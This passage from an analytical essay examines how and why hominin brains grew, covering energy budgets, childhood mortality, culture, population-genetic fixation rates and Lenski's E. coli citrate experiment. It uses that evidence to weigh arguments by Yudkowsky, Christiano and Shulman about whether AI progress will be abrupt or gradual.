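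But the match with real brains is weaker evidence than it seems. The researchers chose the mix of challenges to reproduce the observed adult brain and body sizes, and set several other values by hand. Simulated Neanderthals also reach their full brain size in about a million years, far sooner than the fossils indicate.

### Was the growth gradual or stepped?

The timing of brain growth could offer a clue to its cause. Selection can change brain size quickly, so brains should have reached each new optimal size soon after the optimum rose. A few major improvements in brain design would then have made brains grow in bursts separated by long pauses, while many small improvements would have made them grow gradually.

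Gingerich found steps when he averaged the skulls in blocks of 100,000 years:

| Millions of years ago | Brain size |
|---|---|
| 3.2–2.0 | little change |
| 2.0–1.5 | growth |
| 1.5–0.7 | little change |
| 0.7–0.01 | growth |

He chose that block length because it is about the size of the error in dating a typical skull. But with blocks of 50,000 years, the two periods of growth are indistinguishable from random change. With blocks of 200,000 years, the growth is clear but the pauses look random. A single line through all the skulls shows steady growth. The periods also overlap by several hundred thousand years.

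Other analyses favour gradual growth. Du and colleagues (2018), in *Pattern and process in hominin brain size evolution are scale-dependent*, found a gradual increase across hominins as a whole. Between 64 and 88 per cent of it happened within lineages, depending on how many species they recognised, and the appearance of new, larger-brained species contributed to the rest. Püschel and colleagues reject the idea that brains grew in short bursts separated by long pauses. They found a strong acceleration, with a correlation of 0.74 between how fast a species' brain grew and how recently it lived. Yet *Evolutionary lags in the primate brain size/body size relationship revisited* describes a sharp upturn in brain size relative to body size when *Homo* appeared, about 2.5 million years ago.

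Some of this disagreement comes from measuring different things. Gingerich studied absolute brain volume in one broad lineage, whereas Püschel and colleagues adjusted for body size and treated the species separately. Both patterns could also be real at different scales. Du and colleagues suspect that the apparent slope consists of short episodes of selection separated by periods of little change or random drift, and that all of these were too brief to show up in the fossils.

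The duration of the growth may be more informative than its shape. *Through Time and Across Traits* (Ben-Dor and Barkai, 2026) cites an analysis of 251 fossil sequences from many kinds of organism. Steady change in one direction best described only 5 per cent of them, or 13 per cent with a more sensitive method. Such episodes are usually rare or too short to detect, but hominin brains kept growing, with interruptions, for about two million years, so something must have kept raising the best brain size.

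Ben-Dor and Barkai propose that hominins faced a problem that grew as they responded to it. Their main example is a decline in prey size, which would have forced hunters to catch smaller animals. In the simple model, this would increase the benefit of thinking without changing the algorithms. A series of better algorithms, each making the next more valuable, could also sustain brain growth. Gingerich found no simple match between his turning points and the records of climate, animal life or hominin behaviour, so timing doesn't yet favour either explanation.

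### Did progress become harder?

Yudkowsky argued that if evolution had faced sharply diminishing returns, the later stages of hominin evolution should have taken far longer than the earlier ones. By his figures, the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus* took 3.2 million years, and the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* took 1.8 million. He recognised that these species are arbitrary markers and the two steps might not be equally large. But he thought that brain sizes, tools and signs of language were all evidence of steady or somewhat accelerating progress.

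Tattersall and colleagues compiled average brain volumes that allow a rough test. The table starts with *Australopithecus afarensis* (446 ml) four million years ago and ends with Pleistocene *Homo sapiens* (1,499 ml) 0.3 million years ago. For the midpoint, two million years ago, it uses either the *Homo erectus* skulls from Java and China or the early African skulls that Tattersall and colleagues call *Homo ergaster*.

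| Skulls used for the midpoint | Growth per million years before it | Growth per million years after it |
|---|---|---|
| *Homo erectus* (959 ml) | 257 ml, or 47% | 318 ml, or 30% |
| *Homo ergaster* (825 ml) | 190 ml, or 36% | 396 ml, or 42% |

Growth in millilitres accelerated with either midpoint. Percentage growth slowed with *Homo erectus* as the midpoint and accelerated slightly with *Homo ergaster*. The African *Homo ergaster* skulls are probably the better midpoint, because the Asian *Homo erectus* sample includes much later skulls. Neither row shows close to a tenfold slowdown. *Quantitative uniqueness of human brain evolution revealed through phylogenetic comparative analysis* also finds acceleration, measured against the brain size expected for a primate of the same body mass. Yudkowsky's claim therefore holds for brain volume, at least until the recent shrinkage.

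The inference is much less secure for algorithms. Brain volume could have kept growing after algorithms stopped improving, as long as thinking became more useful or large brains became less of a burden. Yudkowsky also accepted that selection on intelligence probably became stronger over time. If so, the same amount of progress might have required more selection in later periods, and returns could have been constant or falling even as brains grew faster.

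Yudkowsky replied that returns could not have fallen very far. A new mutation that gives its carriers a fraction s more offspring has a chance of only about 2s of spreading to the whole population. That is about 2 per cent for a mutation with a 1 per cent advantage, and 0.02 per cent for one with a 0.01 per cent advantage. If the benefit of each improvement had become tiny, hominin evolution would have almost stopped. This is a good argument that improvements kept increasing the number of offspring, but a weaker one that they kept adding much to ability. When individuals compete for mates or status, being slightly cleverer than a rival can bring a large reward even if it adds little to ability. Yudkowsky conceded this for sexual selection, but it also applies to other kinds of competition within a species.

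Finally, he argued that diminishing returns should have let other species catch up. Many animals are poisonous, for example, but none has poison so much better than its nearest competitors' that it has taken over. Intelligence looks different because only one highly intelligent species is alive today. But humans had close rivals in brain size until those rivals died out. Neanderthal brains averaged 1,415 ml, and brains grew independently in at least three lineages of *Homo*. Yet humans and these rivals inherited much of their design from the same recent ancestors, so the rivals don't show that a chimpanzee's lineage could have caught up.

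## Which resources held brains back, and what released them?

Limited energy, the time it takes to grow up and the risk of dying young kept most animals' brains small. Hominins eased all of these limits through richer food, shared childcare and culture, and culture also made a large brain more useful. Both changes raised the best brain size. The pace of human evolution therefore depended partly on the supply of resources, which supports the reply to the argument for quick last steps.

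### The energy bill

An adult human brain makes up about 2 per cent of the body's mass but uses 20 to 25 per cent of its energy at rest. *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity* puts the energy share at about 8 per cent for monkeys and apes and 3 to 4 per cent for most mammals. The same paper gives roughly 87 per cent for human newborns and 44 per cent for five-year-olds, while *From fossils to mind* gives more than 60 per cent for the period when neurons form connections fastest.

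According to *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron*, a brain's energy use rises in direct proportion to its number of neurons, at about 6 kcal a day per billion. A human brain with 86 billion neurons therefore needs about 516 kcal a day, and a chimpanzee brain with 28 billion needs about 168. Hominins had to find roughly 350 kcal more every day to support the larger brain. The dense packing of neurons they inherited from earlier primates had kept their brains compact, but it did not reduce the energy each neuron used.

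### Did smaller guts pay for larger brains?

In 1995 Leslie Aiello and Peter Wheeler proposed the expensive-tissue hypothesis, which holds that a smaller gut freed energy for a larger human brain. Brain tissue uses over 22 times as much energy as the same amount of muscle, according to *Brains and guts in human evolution*, yet researchers then believed that humans used no more energy for their size than other mammals. Aiello and Wheeler reasoned that some other organ that uses a lot of energy must have shrunk. The human gut is small for a primate of our size, and they argued that a richer diet had allowed it to shrink.

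*Energetics and the evolution of human brain size* (Navarrete, van Schaik and Isler, 2011) tested this on 100 mammal species, including 23 primates. For a given fat-free body mass, the guts and other energy-intensive organs of larger-brained species were no smaller, but these species did have less fat. The paper suggests that fat and brains are alternative protections against starvation, since a cleverer animal can find other food when its usual supply fails.

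Aiello and Wheeler replied, in National Geographic's *Did humans trade guts for brains?*, that they had meant to explain humans, not mammals in general. The results for primates alone fit neither side well, because primates with larger brains tended to have larger guts and the link with fat disappeared. Isler thought the team might have overestimated the body size of some small-brained primates, such as lemurs, which store fat in odd places like their tails. Humans don't fit the fat trade-off either, because fat makes up 14 to 26 per cent of a healthy adult's body, compared with 3 to 10 per cent in chimpanzees and bonobos.

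The best support for Aiello and Wheeler's hypothesis comes from fish. Scientific American reports that guppies bred for larger brains had smaller guts, by 20 per cent in males and 8 per cent in females, and produced 19 per cent fewer offspring. *Comparative support for the expensive tissue hypothesis* found a similar trade-off across cichlid species in Lake Tanganyika. Brains and guts can evidently compete for energy, but the mammal data give little reason to think that smaller guts freed the energy for hominins' larger brains.

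Humans also use more energy than the hypothesis assumed. The doubly labelled water method measures energy use by tracking how quickly rare forms of hydrogen and oxygen in the water leave the body. By this measure, humans use about 400 kcal a day more than chimpanzees and bonobos, 635 more than gorillas and 820 more than orangutans, after adjusting for body size and activity. An extra 400 kcal would cover the roughly 350 that the additional neurons need.

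Yegian, Heymsfield and colleagues (2024), in *Metabolic scaling, energy allocation tradeoffs, and the evolution of humans' unique metabolism*, reached a similar conclusion by comparing primates with other mammals of the same size in similar environments. Nonhuman primates used about as much energy as expected, but people in several small-scale societies used exceptionally large amounts, both at rest and when active. This change may have left a trace in the skeleton. *The aorta in humans and African great apes* reports that the aorta, the main artery from the heart, is wider relative to body mass in humans than in chimpanzees and gorillas. The aorta leaves an impression on the spine in humans and Neanderthals but not in great apes, so the common ancestor of humans and Neanderthals may already have had a larger energy budget.

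### How many hours would a hominin have to eat?

A larger energy budget removes the need for a shrinking gut, but hominins still had to find the food. Fonseca-Azevedo and Herculano-Houzel (2012), in *Metabolic constraint imposes tradeoff between body size and number of brain neurons*, calculated how long a primate must spend eating raw food to support its body and brain:

1. They estimated the daily energy needs of 11 primate species from body mass and divided them by the hours each species spends feeding. Intake per hour came to about 25.4 × M^0.526 kcal, where M is body mass in kilograms.
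2. The body needs about 70 × M^0.75 kcal a day.
3. The brain needs 6 kcal a day per billion neurons.
4. Dividing the total need by the hourly intake gives the hours of feeding.

A 65 kg human needs about 1,600 kcal a day for the body and 516 for the brain. Each hour of feeding supplies about 228 kcal, so the person would need to feed for 9.3 hours a day. With a chimpanzee's number of neurons, the same person would need 7.8 hours.

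A primate's energy needs rise faster with body mass than its energy intake does, so beyond a certain size a heavier body leaves less energy for the brain. The table gives the largest brain a primate could support on raw food.

| Hours of feeding per day | Most neurons | Body mass at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 23 billion | 8 kg |
| 8 | 53 billion | 24 kg |
| 10 | 113 billion | 64 kg |

Gorillas feed for almost 8 hours a day on average and nearly 10 at most. Fonseca-Azevedo and Herculano-Houzel calculate that, on raw food, *Australopithecus afarensis* would have needed about 7.5 hours a day, *Homo erectus* more than 8 and modern humans more than 9. They conclude that *Homo erectus* probably cooked, since cooked food is easier to chew and yields more energy.

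The calculation is good evidence that energy limited brain size, but much weaker evidence that cooking lifted the limit. The hourly intake is estimated from assumed needs, and most of the species in the sample eat mainly plants. *Human Brain Expansion during Evolution Is Independent of Fire Control and Cooking* objects that early hominins probably ate more meat and fat. If their diet yielded 20 per cent more energy per hour, even a modern human would need to feed for less than 8 hours a day, about as long as gorillas do now.

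Cooking fits the later growth of hominin brains better than the earlier growth. *Homo erectus* appeared about two million years ago, but González-Forero and Gómez-Robles note that control of fire probably arose or became established in the Middle Pleistocene, which began about 770,000 years ago.

### Childhood and the risk of early death

Large brains take longer to grow and to train. Human brain volume peaks at about age 12, whereas chimpanzees reach their adult brain size between two and five. An animal that dies during this period has used resources to grow a brain but left no offspring.

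Shulman worked through the effect in an interview with Patel, *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*. Suppose that half of the surviving young die every three months, as might happen to a small mammal or lizard:

1. One animal in two reaches three months.
2. Reaching 30 months takes ten halvings, so one in 1,024 gets that far.
3. Extending childhood from 3 to 30 months therefore adds nine halvings, and leaves one in 512 of those that reached three months.

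Shulman counts all ten halvings and gives the loss as a factor of 1,024. Even with nine, each survivor would have to leave more than 500 times as many offspring for the extra learning to be worthwhile.

A long-lived animal loses far fewer of its young when childhood lengthens. If, for illustration, 2 per cent of the young died each year and childhood was extended from 5 to 15 years, 82 per cent of those who reached five would survive to 15. Mortality therefore had to fall before a long childhood could be advantageous, which is a clear case of path dependence.

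Training an AI model doesn't carry the risk of death that an animal faces while it learns, so training a model for ten times as long costs roughly ten times as much. Shulman concludes that animals are undertrained for the size of their brains. He relies on Chinchilla scaling, a result from the AI company DeepMind about how much data a model of a given size should be trained on. He says a human-sized brain would ideally get many millions of years of education.

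A rough calculation gives a similar answer. DeepMind's result works out at about 20 pieces of text per parameter. If each of the brain's roughly 100 trillion connections counts as a parameter, and the brain takes in two pieces of information per second, it would need about 30 million years to reach that ratio. But this assumes that brains learn as language models do, and Shulman himself says that brains are more efficient. Our ancestors would probably have gained from more learning time, but nobody knows how much. If the gain were large, AI developers could take a design no better than an ape's brain and get further with it than evolution did by training it for longer.

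### The limits at birth

According to the traditional explanation, called the obstetrical dilemma, walking upright kept the pelvis narrow while brains grew, so mothers had to give birth to helpless babies before their heads became too large. Nelson (2016) disputes this in *The Obstetrical Dilemma*, noting that human pregnancies last about 38 weeks, which is longer than expected for a primate of our size, while chimpanzee pregnancies last only 32 to 34. Nelson also argues that wider hips need not make walking less efficient, and that babies' broad shoulders, as well as their heads, make birth difficult.

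He describes an alternative from Holly Dunsworth and colleagues, who propose that birth happens when the fetus is about to need more energy than its mother can supply. If so, the limit at birth is largely another energy limit. Human newborns have about a third of their adult brain volume, compared with about 40 per cent in chimpanzees, so more of the growth happens after birth, when other people can help provide food.

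Steven Piantadosi and Celeste Kidd suggested that the helplessness of infants drove brains to grow. Helpless infants need intelligent parents, intelligent parents need large brains, and larger brains require earlier births, which make infants more helpless still. But in their model the result depends on a species' initial brain size and length of pregnancy. Nelson reads their model as implying that an ancestor like *Sahelanthropus*, with its ape-sized brain and a pregnancy of about 34 weeks, was as likely to evolve towards smaller brains and longer pregnancies as the reverse.

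### Competition with immunity and muscle

Shulman argues that brains also had to compete with the immune system. Infectious disease killed a large share of people for most of history, so energy spent on immunity saved lives. Someone who needed 20 per cent less energy was also much more likely to survive a famine. Selection removes mutations fastest when they harm the traits that matter most for survival. If resistance to malaria mattered more than slightly better planning on a hunt, mutations that harmed the brain would have lasted longer in the population than those that harmed immunity. This is plausible, but Shulman gives no measurement of how much energy the brain took from the immune system.

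Some evidence points to a trade-off between brain and muscle. Scientific American describes two studies from Duke University suggesting that human evolution shifted fuel from muscles to the brain. *Exceptional Evolutionary Divergence of Human Muscle and Brain Metabolomes* found that the chemistry of both tissues changed unusually fast in humans. *A trade-off between cognitive and physical performance* reports that mental and physical performance compete in living people, and that brain function holds up better. The total energy saving is unknown.

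Shulman thinks the benefits and drawbacks of extra cognitive ability stayed nearly balanced even in recent history. He estimates that doubling the size of the human brain would raise its share of resting energy use from 20 to 40 per cent and add about two standard deviations of cognitive ability. For a hunter-gatherer, a stronger throw or a better chance of surviving an infection might have been more valuable.

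### Which pressures produce a human-sized brain?

Isler and van Schaik suggest in *How Humans Evolved Large Brains* that if almost every primate would benefit from being cleverer, differences in brain size may mostly reflect how well each species can avoid the drawbacks of a larger brain. González-Forero's simulations include both the benefits and the drawbacks. They assume that a kilogram of brain uses about ten times as much energy as a kilogram of ordinary body tissue, and test which challenges make a larger brain worth the extra energy.

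*A model for brain life history evolution* describes an early version of the model, in which individuals struggled only against nature and had no social life except possibly their mothers' care. Brains and bodies of ancient human size still evolved. *Inference of ecological and social drivers of human brain-size evolution* (González-Forero and Gardner, 2018) then added cooperation and competition. Cooperation made brains smaller because individuals could rely on a partner's skills. Competition between individuals could start an arms race in brain size, but the resulting human-sized brains needed too much energy to last.

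In the model, getting food from a difficult environment matters much more than outwitting rivals. Cooperation here means foraging with a partner of the same age, so the result doesn't count against shared childcare. Human-sized brains evolve in the model only if mothers or other adults give substantial care. Isler similarly argues in Medical Xpress (2011) that ape mothers, who get no help, can raise only one infant every five to eight years, whereas shared care allowed humans to have larger brains and also have children more often.

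The outcome also depends on a lineage's starting point. In González-Forero's version of the model, the conditions that produce modern humans can make brains collapse in size if the ancestors did not already have large bodies. This directly supports path dependence, though only in a simulation.

González-Forero and Gómez-Robles report that simulated Neanderthals have brains 45 per cent larger than those of *Homo erectus* but only 7 per cent more skill, because the model assumes that maintaining a memory took more energy for Neanderthals. The researchers suggest that the later skills might have been more complex, but the model does not measure complexity.

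### How culture and brains reinforced each other

The simulations produce the largest brains only if people can keep gaining from further learning, and culture is the likeliest reason they could. Shulman describes humans as having entered a "self-reinforcing niche". Combined with Isler's points about food and childcare, his account gives a loop:

1. Tools and fire increased the energy that hominins got from their food, so they could support larger brains.
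2. Language and teaching let children learn more useful skills in the same time, which raised the payoff to a large brain.
3. Skilled adults could feed and protect children for longer, so more of them lived to use what they had learned.
4. Larger brains and longer childhoods let people learn more and pass on more, which led to better tools and teaching.

Changes in motivation helped too. Humans keep playing as adults and copy one another more eagerly than other primates do, so they spend more time learning. Other primates also make discoveries, such as using sticks to extract termites, but they rarely teach these skills and easily lose them.

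This loop could have produced rapid change without any new algorithm, but it fits some periods better than others. Brain volume had roughly doubled by the time of *Homo erectus*. Stone tools became complex enough to suggest cumulative culture only later, in the Middle Pleistocene, so simple tools and more meat are likelier causes of the early growth. The loop also eventually stopped, since culture advanced fastest after brains had stopped growing.

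Shulman treats this history as evidence that scaling can work in AI. Predators, disease and famine kept other animals from scaling up their brains, and none of these limits a neural network. AI systems also start out in a culture with plenty of jobs that reward intelligence. He may be right, but the same history weakens the argument that the last steps in AI will be quick. If human brains grew quickly because food, survival and culture improved together, the speed of that growth is poor evidence that only a few design changes remained.

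### Why not elephants or whales?

Early death can't explain why elephants and whales didn't follow the same path, because both live long enough to benefit from a long childhood. Shulman argues that they had less to gain, partly because whales have no hands. Larger brains also evolve only if each increase in size leads to more surviving offspring at the time, however valuable language might be a million years later. Social animals tend to have larger brains because they must remember who helped them and who is dangerous, but further increases usually stop helping before a species can develop language and technology.

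His guess that they gain four to ten times less than humans doesn't fully support this answer. Energy use rises more slowly than body mass, roughly as mass to the power of 0.75, but an elephant still uses about 16 times as much energy as a human, and an orca about 22 times as much. A human-sized brain would use such a small share of that energy that even a tenfold smaller benefit should have been enough. Some other obstacle must have mattered, perhaps their more widely spaced neurons or the lack of any way to start the cultural loop.

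### What was evolution selecting for?

Christiano's reply to the case for a fast takeoff starts from this late change in which abilities helped animals leave more offspring. Evolution selects for surviving offspring, and progress on that measure is gradual. Traits it isn't selecting for can change very quickly as side effects. For most of the history of brains, being able to do science or engineering would have given an animal few extra offspring. Chimpanzees' failure at such work therefore doesn't show that an animal capable of it was hard to evolve.

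AI developers, by contrast, select for usefulness throughout, so Christiano expects usefulness to improve steadily. He suggested in an interview that a mind only as clever as a crow might well outperform humans at science and engineering if it were designed for them.

He also argued that the human case can shift our beliefs only by a limited amount, because the difference in selection might explain the human leap. If someone had given that explanation a 25 per cent chance in advance, and it would have made the leap certain, then observing the leap could multiply their odds that intelligence is unlike other technologies by at most four.

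In their dialogue, Yudkowsky answered that evolution had not selected humans for technology either. Human brains evolved to make handaxes and water pouches and to outwit other humans, yet they proved general enough to build nuclear power stations. He thinks chimpanzees can't build one because their intelligence isn't general, and the project requires mastering many fields that their ancestors never faced.

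Yudkowsky called Christiano's reply an argument from ignorance. He said Christiano had identified a difference between evolution and AI development but then returned to his default expectation of smooth progress, without working out how the difference would change the curve. Yudkowsky also argued that a system with 95 per cent of the necessary technology may have less than 10 per cent of the impact. His example was that no chimpanzee has got a tenth of the way to the Moon. He added that AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, broke the trend in playing strength with little innovation. Shulman attributed AlphaGo's jump to DeepMind's enormous increase in spending on Go software, which meant that resources had jumped too.

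Yudkowsky conceded that selecting directly for generality should change the curve at least somewhat. He also accepted that neural networks had entered some fields by another route, learning shallow patterns from very large amounts of data.

Yudkowsky's point about handaxes is strong because it shows that selection for a few practical tasks can produce ability at many others. But a nuclear power station, like the Moon landing, also depends on cumulative culture. Christiano's reply is strongest as an objection to using such achievements to measure how much brains changed. It is weaker against the possibility that some small design changes greatly widen what a mind can learn.

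Useful AI systems that fall short of human-level general intelligence fit Christiano's view better, but Yudkowsky's view also allows them. Shulman suggested that more decisive evidence for Yudkowsky's view would be a sudden improvement in AI's programming or mathematics that was far larger than the gain from the transformer and came from a single discovery rather than from greater inputs.

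## Could the last steps have stalled for want of earlier ones?

The last steps towards human intelligence could have stalled because earlier ones were missing. If a gene variant helps only when another is present, selection barely favours it until the other is common, so a small and valuable change can take a long time to evolve. Formulas from population genetics give rough estimates of these delays, and one laboratory population of bacteria had a delay of about 31,000 generations. Nobody knows whether human intelligence was delayed in the same way.

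### How fast does a useful variant spread?

Suppose that carriers of a new variant leave 1 + s times as many offspring as other members of a population of N animals. The variant's chance of reaching fixation is only about 2s, because at first it has so few carriers that bad luck can easily wipe it out. The formula follows from treating each copy's number of descendant copies as random, with an average of 1 + s:

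1. Let p be the chance that the descendants of a single copy never die out.
2. They die out only if every copy in the next generation eventually leaves no descendants. For a Poisson distribution, the usual model of random counts, this gives 1 − p = e^(−(1+s)p).
3. When p and s are small, the right-hand side is close to 1 − (1+s)p + p²/2. Cancelling terms leaves s·p ≈ p²/2, so p ≈ 2s.

If the variant does spread, it takes about 2·ln(N)/s generations, because the ratio of carriers to non-carriers grows by a factor of 1 + s each generation and has to rise from about 1/N to about N, a factor of N².

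Yudkowsky says a variant with a 3 per cent advantage takes 875 generations to spread through a population of 500,000. The formula gives the same figure: 2 × 13.12 ÷ 0.03 ≈ 875. (Animals carry two copies of most genes, but counting copies rather than animals raises the answer only to 921.) The size of the advantage matters much more than the size of the population. *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)* (Yudkowsky, 2007) gives 768 generations for the same variant in a population of 100,000, and 2,763 for a variant with a 1 per cent advantage in a population of a million.

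Even 2,763 generations is less than 1% of the roughly 300,000 since hominins split from chimpanzees. So once a clearly useful variant had started to spread, it had plenty of time to finish spreading.

### The wait for the right mutation

The mutation has to happen first, and that can take much longer. If μ is the chance that one copy of a gene mutates in the right way in a given generation, a population with 2N copies produces 2Nμ such mutations per generation. Only a fraction 2s of them spread, so the average wait for one that spreads is 1/(2Nμ·2s) generations.

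A typical value for μ is 10⁻⁸, roughly the error rate for a single letter of DNA. With a 3 per cent advantage, the wait is about 83,000 generations in a population of 10,000 and about 1,700 in a population of 500,000. At twenty years per generation, those waits are about 1.7 million years and 33,000 years. A larger population therefore speeds up evolution, much as more researchers speed up the development of a technology. Geneticists often put the breeding population of our ancestors at around 10,000, which would have meant long waits for hominins.

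The formula assumes that only one mutation can produce the required effect, but often many could produce a similar one, especially on a trait such as brain size that depends on many genes. The table shows how much this matters. Its last column gives the number of steps that would fit into 300,000 generations if each could begin only after the previous one had finished.

| Population | Mutations that would serve | Wait (generations) | Spread (generations) | Steps in 300,000 generations |
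|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | 83,000 | 610 | about 4 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 830 | 610 | about 200 |
| 500,000 | 1 | 1,700 | 875 | about 120 |
| 500,000 | 100 | 17 | 875 | about 340 |

Existing variation can remove the wait for a new mutation. If 1 per cent of the gene copies in a population of 10,000 already carry a variant when it becomes useful, there are 200 copies, and the chance that all of them disappear is negligible. Hominins might therefore have had time for anywhere from a handful of dependent steps to hundreds. To narrow that range, researchers would need to know how many different mutations could have produced each step, which they don't know for any of the changes that made human brains distinctive.

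### When one variant needs another

In a 2007 essay, Yudkowsky considers a variant B that gives a 5 per cent advantage to animals that also have variant A, and none to the rest. When only 1 per cent of the population has A, B's average advantage is 0.05 per cent and its chance of spreading is 0.1 per cent. Once the whole population has A, that chance rises to 10 per cent. A third variant that needs both A and B is unlikely to spread until both are common.

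The steps can partly overlap. Once half the population has A, a new B mutation has half the chance of spreading that it would have if everyone had A. B may also persist at low frequency, neither helpful nor harmful, until A makes it useful.

A genetic variant may also depend on an earlier change that isn't genetic. A long childhood, for example, might have been an advantage only after mortality had fallen, and several previously useless variants could then have started to spread at once. This would look like a burst of rapid progress, but the fall in mortality would explain its speed.

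We also can't infer the order of the steps from the finished organ. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky describes a mechanism in which part B comes to depend on part A, then C on both, and then a new version of A on B and C. After that, removing any of the three breaks the mechanism, even though it evolved one piece at a time.

### The bacteria that took 31,000 generations to use citrate

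In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski started twelve identical populations of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli*. His group moves a hundredth of each culture to fresh liquid every day and freezes samples every 500 generations, so researchers can later revive the ancestors. The liquid contains a little glucose for food and about twelve times as much citrate as glucose. *E. coli* can use citrate as food only when there is no oxygen, because the gene for the protein that carries citrate into the cell stays switched off when oxygen is present.

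*Genomic analysis of a key innovation in an experimental Escherichia coli population* (Blount, Barrick and colleagues, 2012) describes how one population evolved the ability to grow on citrate in oxygen after about 31,000 generations. A cell accidentally duplicated a short stretch of DNA, which put a copy of the citrate carrier gene next to a promoter (a DNA switch) that works in oxygen. At first the cells could barely grow on citrate. Extra copies of this arrangement improved their growth, and by 33,000 generations the citrate users had become dominant and the population had grown several-fold. None of the other eleven populations had evolved the trait after more than 60,000 generations.

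Both parts existed from the start, and the mutation only connected them. The argument for quick last steps in AI implies that this kind of step should be easy, but this one took about 15 years of uninterrupted evolution.

To find out whether earlier mutations had mattered, Lenski's group restarted evolution from 270 frozen clones, each descended from a single cell. Citrate users appeared 17 times, from 13 of the clones, and all 13 came from generation 20,000 or later. The change was too rare to measure in the original strain, and Blount and colleagues put its chance at no more than about one in 2.8 trillion per cell in each generation.

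By 20,000 generations the population had split into three lineages. In the one that later evolved the trait, 8 of 37 clones evolved it again, compared with 4 of 152 in the other two. Blount and colleagues infer that at least two earlier mutations made the trait more likely to evolve, one before the three lineages separated and one in the successful lineage.

### The same trait within weeks

Van Hofwegen, Hovde and Minnich (2016), in *Rapid Evolution of Citrate Utilization by Escherichia coli by Direct Selection*, obtained 46 independent citrate-using mutants, some after as few as 12 generations, and strong growth on citrate within 100. The mutations were of the same kind as in Lenski's population, but the selection was different. Their flasks had either no food except citrate or enough other food for about six generations, and in the second case they waited a week between transfers instead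 of a day. A cell that could use citrate even slightly therefore had days to multiply while its neighbours starved. Van Hofwegen and colleagues concluded that the long delay in Lenski's experiment was an artefact of its conditions.

Their fastest results came from a different strain, K-12. Over nine weeks, citrate users appeared in 15 of 16 flasks of K-12 but in only 6 of 12 flasks of the strain Lenski had started with. *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype* points out that a cell has to expel another useful molecule to take in citrate, and that K-12 can already recover that molecule, whereas Lenski's strain needs a further mutation to do so. Van Hofwegen and colleagues did not continue with Lenski's strain until it grew strongly on citrate, so the figure of 100 generations applies only to K-12.

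Blount and Lenski replied in a blog post, which *An Intelligent Design Creationist disputes the evolution of citrate utilization* (2016) quotes at length. They accepted the data but rejected the interpretation. Their own replays had also produced citrate users within weeks when they started with the right genetic background and grew the cells on plates with little food except citrate. They said they had never set out to evolve the trait quickly, and that a faster route under other conditions did not change how slow and rare it had been under theirs. They also rejected the claim that no new genetic information had evolved, because by that standard a new book written in existing words would contain no new information.

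Taylor's article in The Scientist, *Similar Data, Different Conclusions*, called the dispute more about semantics than science. The word "contingency" adds to the confusion. *Escherichia coli adaptation under prolonged resource exhaustion is characterized by extreme parallelism* notes that people use it both for an unlikely event and for one that becomes likely once something else has happened. In Lenski's population, the trait depended on earlier mutations and was still rare after they had occurred.

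The two experiments are compatible. The first step took tens of generations under strong selection for using citrate, and about a thousand times as many under selection mainly for growth on glucose. How long a step took in evolution can therefore depend more on what selection was favouring than on how hard the step was, which supports Christiano's reply about human intelligence.

### Why the first step failed for so long

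According to *Fine-tuning citrate synthase flux potentiates and refines metabolic innovation*, two mutations are enough for a cell to make full use of citrate, but the bacteria apparently could not evolve this ability by that short route without earlier mutations. Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018), in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*, found a likely reason. They inserted the first of the two mutations into the original strain and 23 later strains, then grew each altered strain in competition with a matching strain that lacked the mutation.

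The mutation gave the original strain an advantage of about 1 per cent, close to the smallest difference the test can detect. It gave the strain where the trait eventually appeared an advantage of a little over 2 per cent. But the mutation was harmful in 11 of the 23 other strains, and in five of those it reduced competitive fitness by more than 20 per cent.

The first step was therefore probably useful from the beginning, but cells that took it lost out to rivals with better mutations for growing on glucose. Some lineages then changed in ways that made using citrate harmful, and only later mutations restored the benefit. *Evolution of a cross-feeding interaction following a key innovation* links that recovery to an earlier adaptation to feeding on acetate released by other cells in the population. By then, large improvements had also become rarer, so a lineage that used citrate poorly could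 survive long enough to improve.

Early steps can therefore prevent later ones as well as make them possible. The effect of rival lineages may not apply to hominins, though, because these bacteria reproduce asexually. When helpful mutations arise in two different cells, their lineages compete until one replaces the other, whereas in a sexual species a single descendant can inherit both mutations.

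### Better algorithms in small brains

A large enough brain may have been one of the earlier steps. In a footnote to *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky argues that hominins with spider-sized brains would have found it much harder to evolve human-level intelligence. A better algorithm would bring less benefit in a smaller brain, so selection would favour it less. Halving a mutation's advantage halves its chance of spreading and doubles the time it takes to spread. He writes that if every advantage were a thousand times smaller, the adaptation "does not evolve at all".

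A thousandfold cut would reduce a 3 per cent advantage to 0.003 per cent, and the chance of fixation from 6 per cent to 0.006 per cent. In a population of 10,000, a variant with no effect has a 0.005 per cent chance of spreading by luck, so selection would hardly improve the better algorithm's chance of spreading.

But real spiders live in far larger populations. Among a billion of them, a mutation with that tiny advantage would start to spread successfully about once every 800 generations, though it would then need more than a million generations to reach the whole population. "Not at all" is too strong a claim for small animals in general. It is more convincing for a species with few members, and only if an algorithm's benefit shrinks in proportion to the brain.

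If Yudkowsky is right, hominins could have gained a series of better algorithms soon after their brains grew for some other reason, such as richer food. Gaining them quickly would not mean that the algorithms were simple, because they might have been possible for a long time but not worth having in a smaller brain.

### Wheels and engineers

Evolution can also miss a design because no series of useful steps leads to it. Yudkowsky's example is the freely rotating wheel, which, as far as biologists knew in 2007, had evolved only three times. Two of these wheels are microscopic: the rotor in ATP synthase (the molecule that produces the cell's chemical fuel) and the spinning tail of some bacteria. Wheels are very efficient, but an animal gains nothing from a partly formed one, and selection can't favour a part because it will be useful later. An engineer can picture the finished wheel and work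 backwards. Yudkowsky adds that a programmer can design a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon.

He concludes that no step should be harder for engineers than it was for natural selection, although selection had a head start of hundreds of millions of years. He would be astonished if AI took 80 years to reach the level of *Homo erectus* and another 90 to reach that of *Homo sapiens*, because evolution took much less time over the second stage than the first. Anyone who could build a *Homo erectus* mind would already have most of the parts of a *Homo sapiens* mind. He accepts that engineers might find the early stage far easier than evolution did and the late stage only slightly easier, but he sees no evidence for this.

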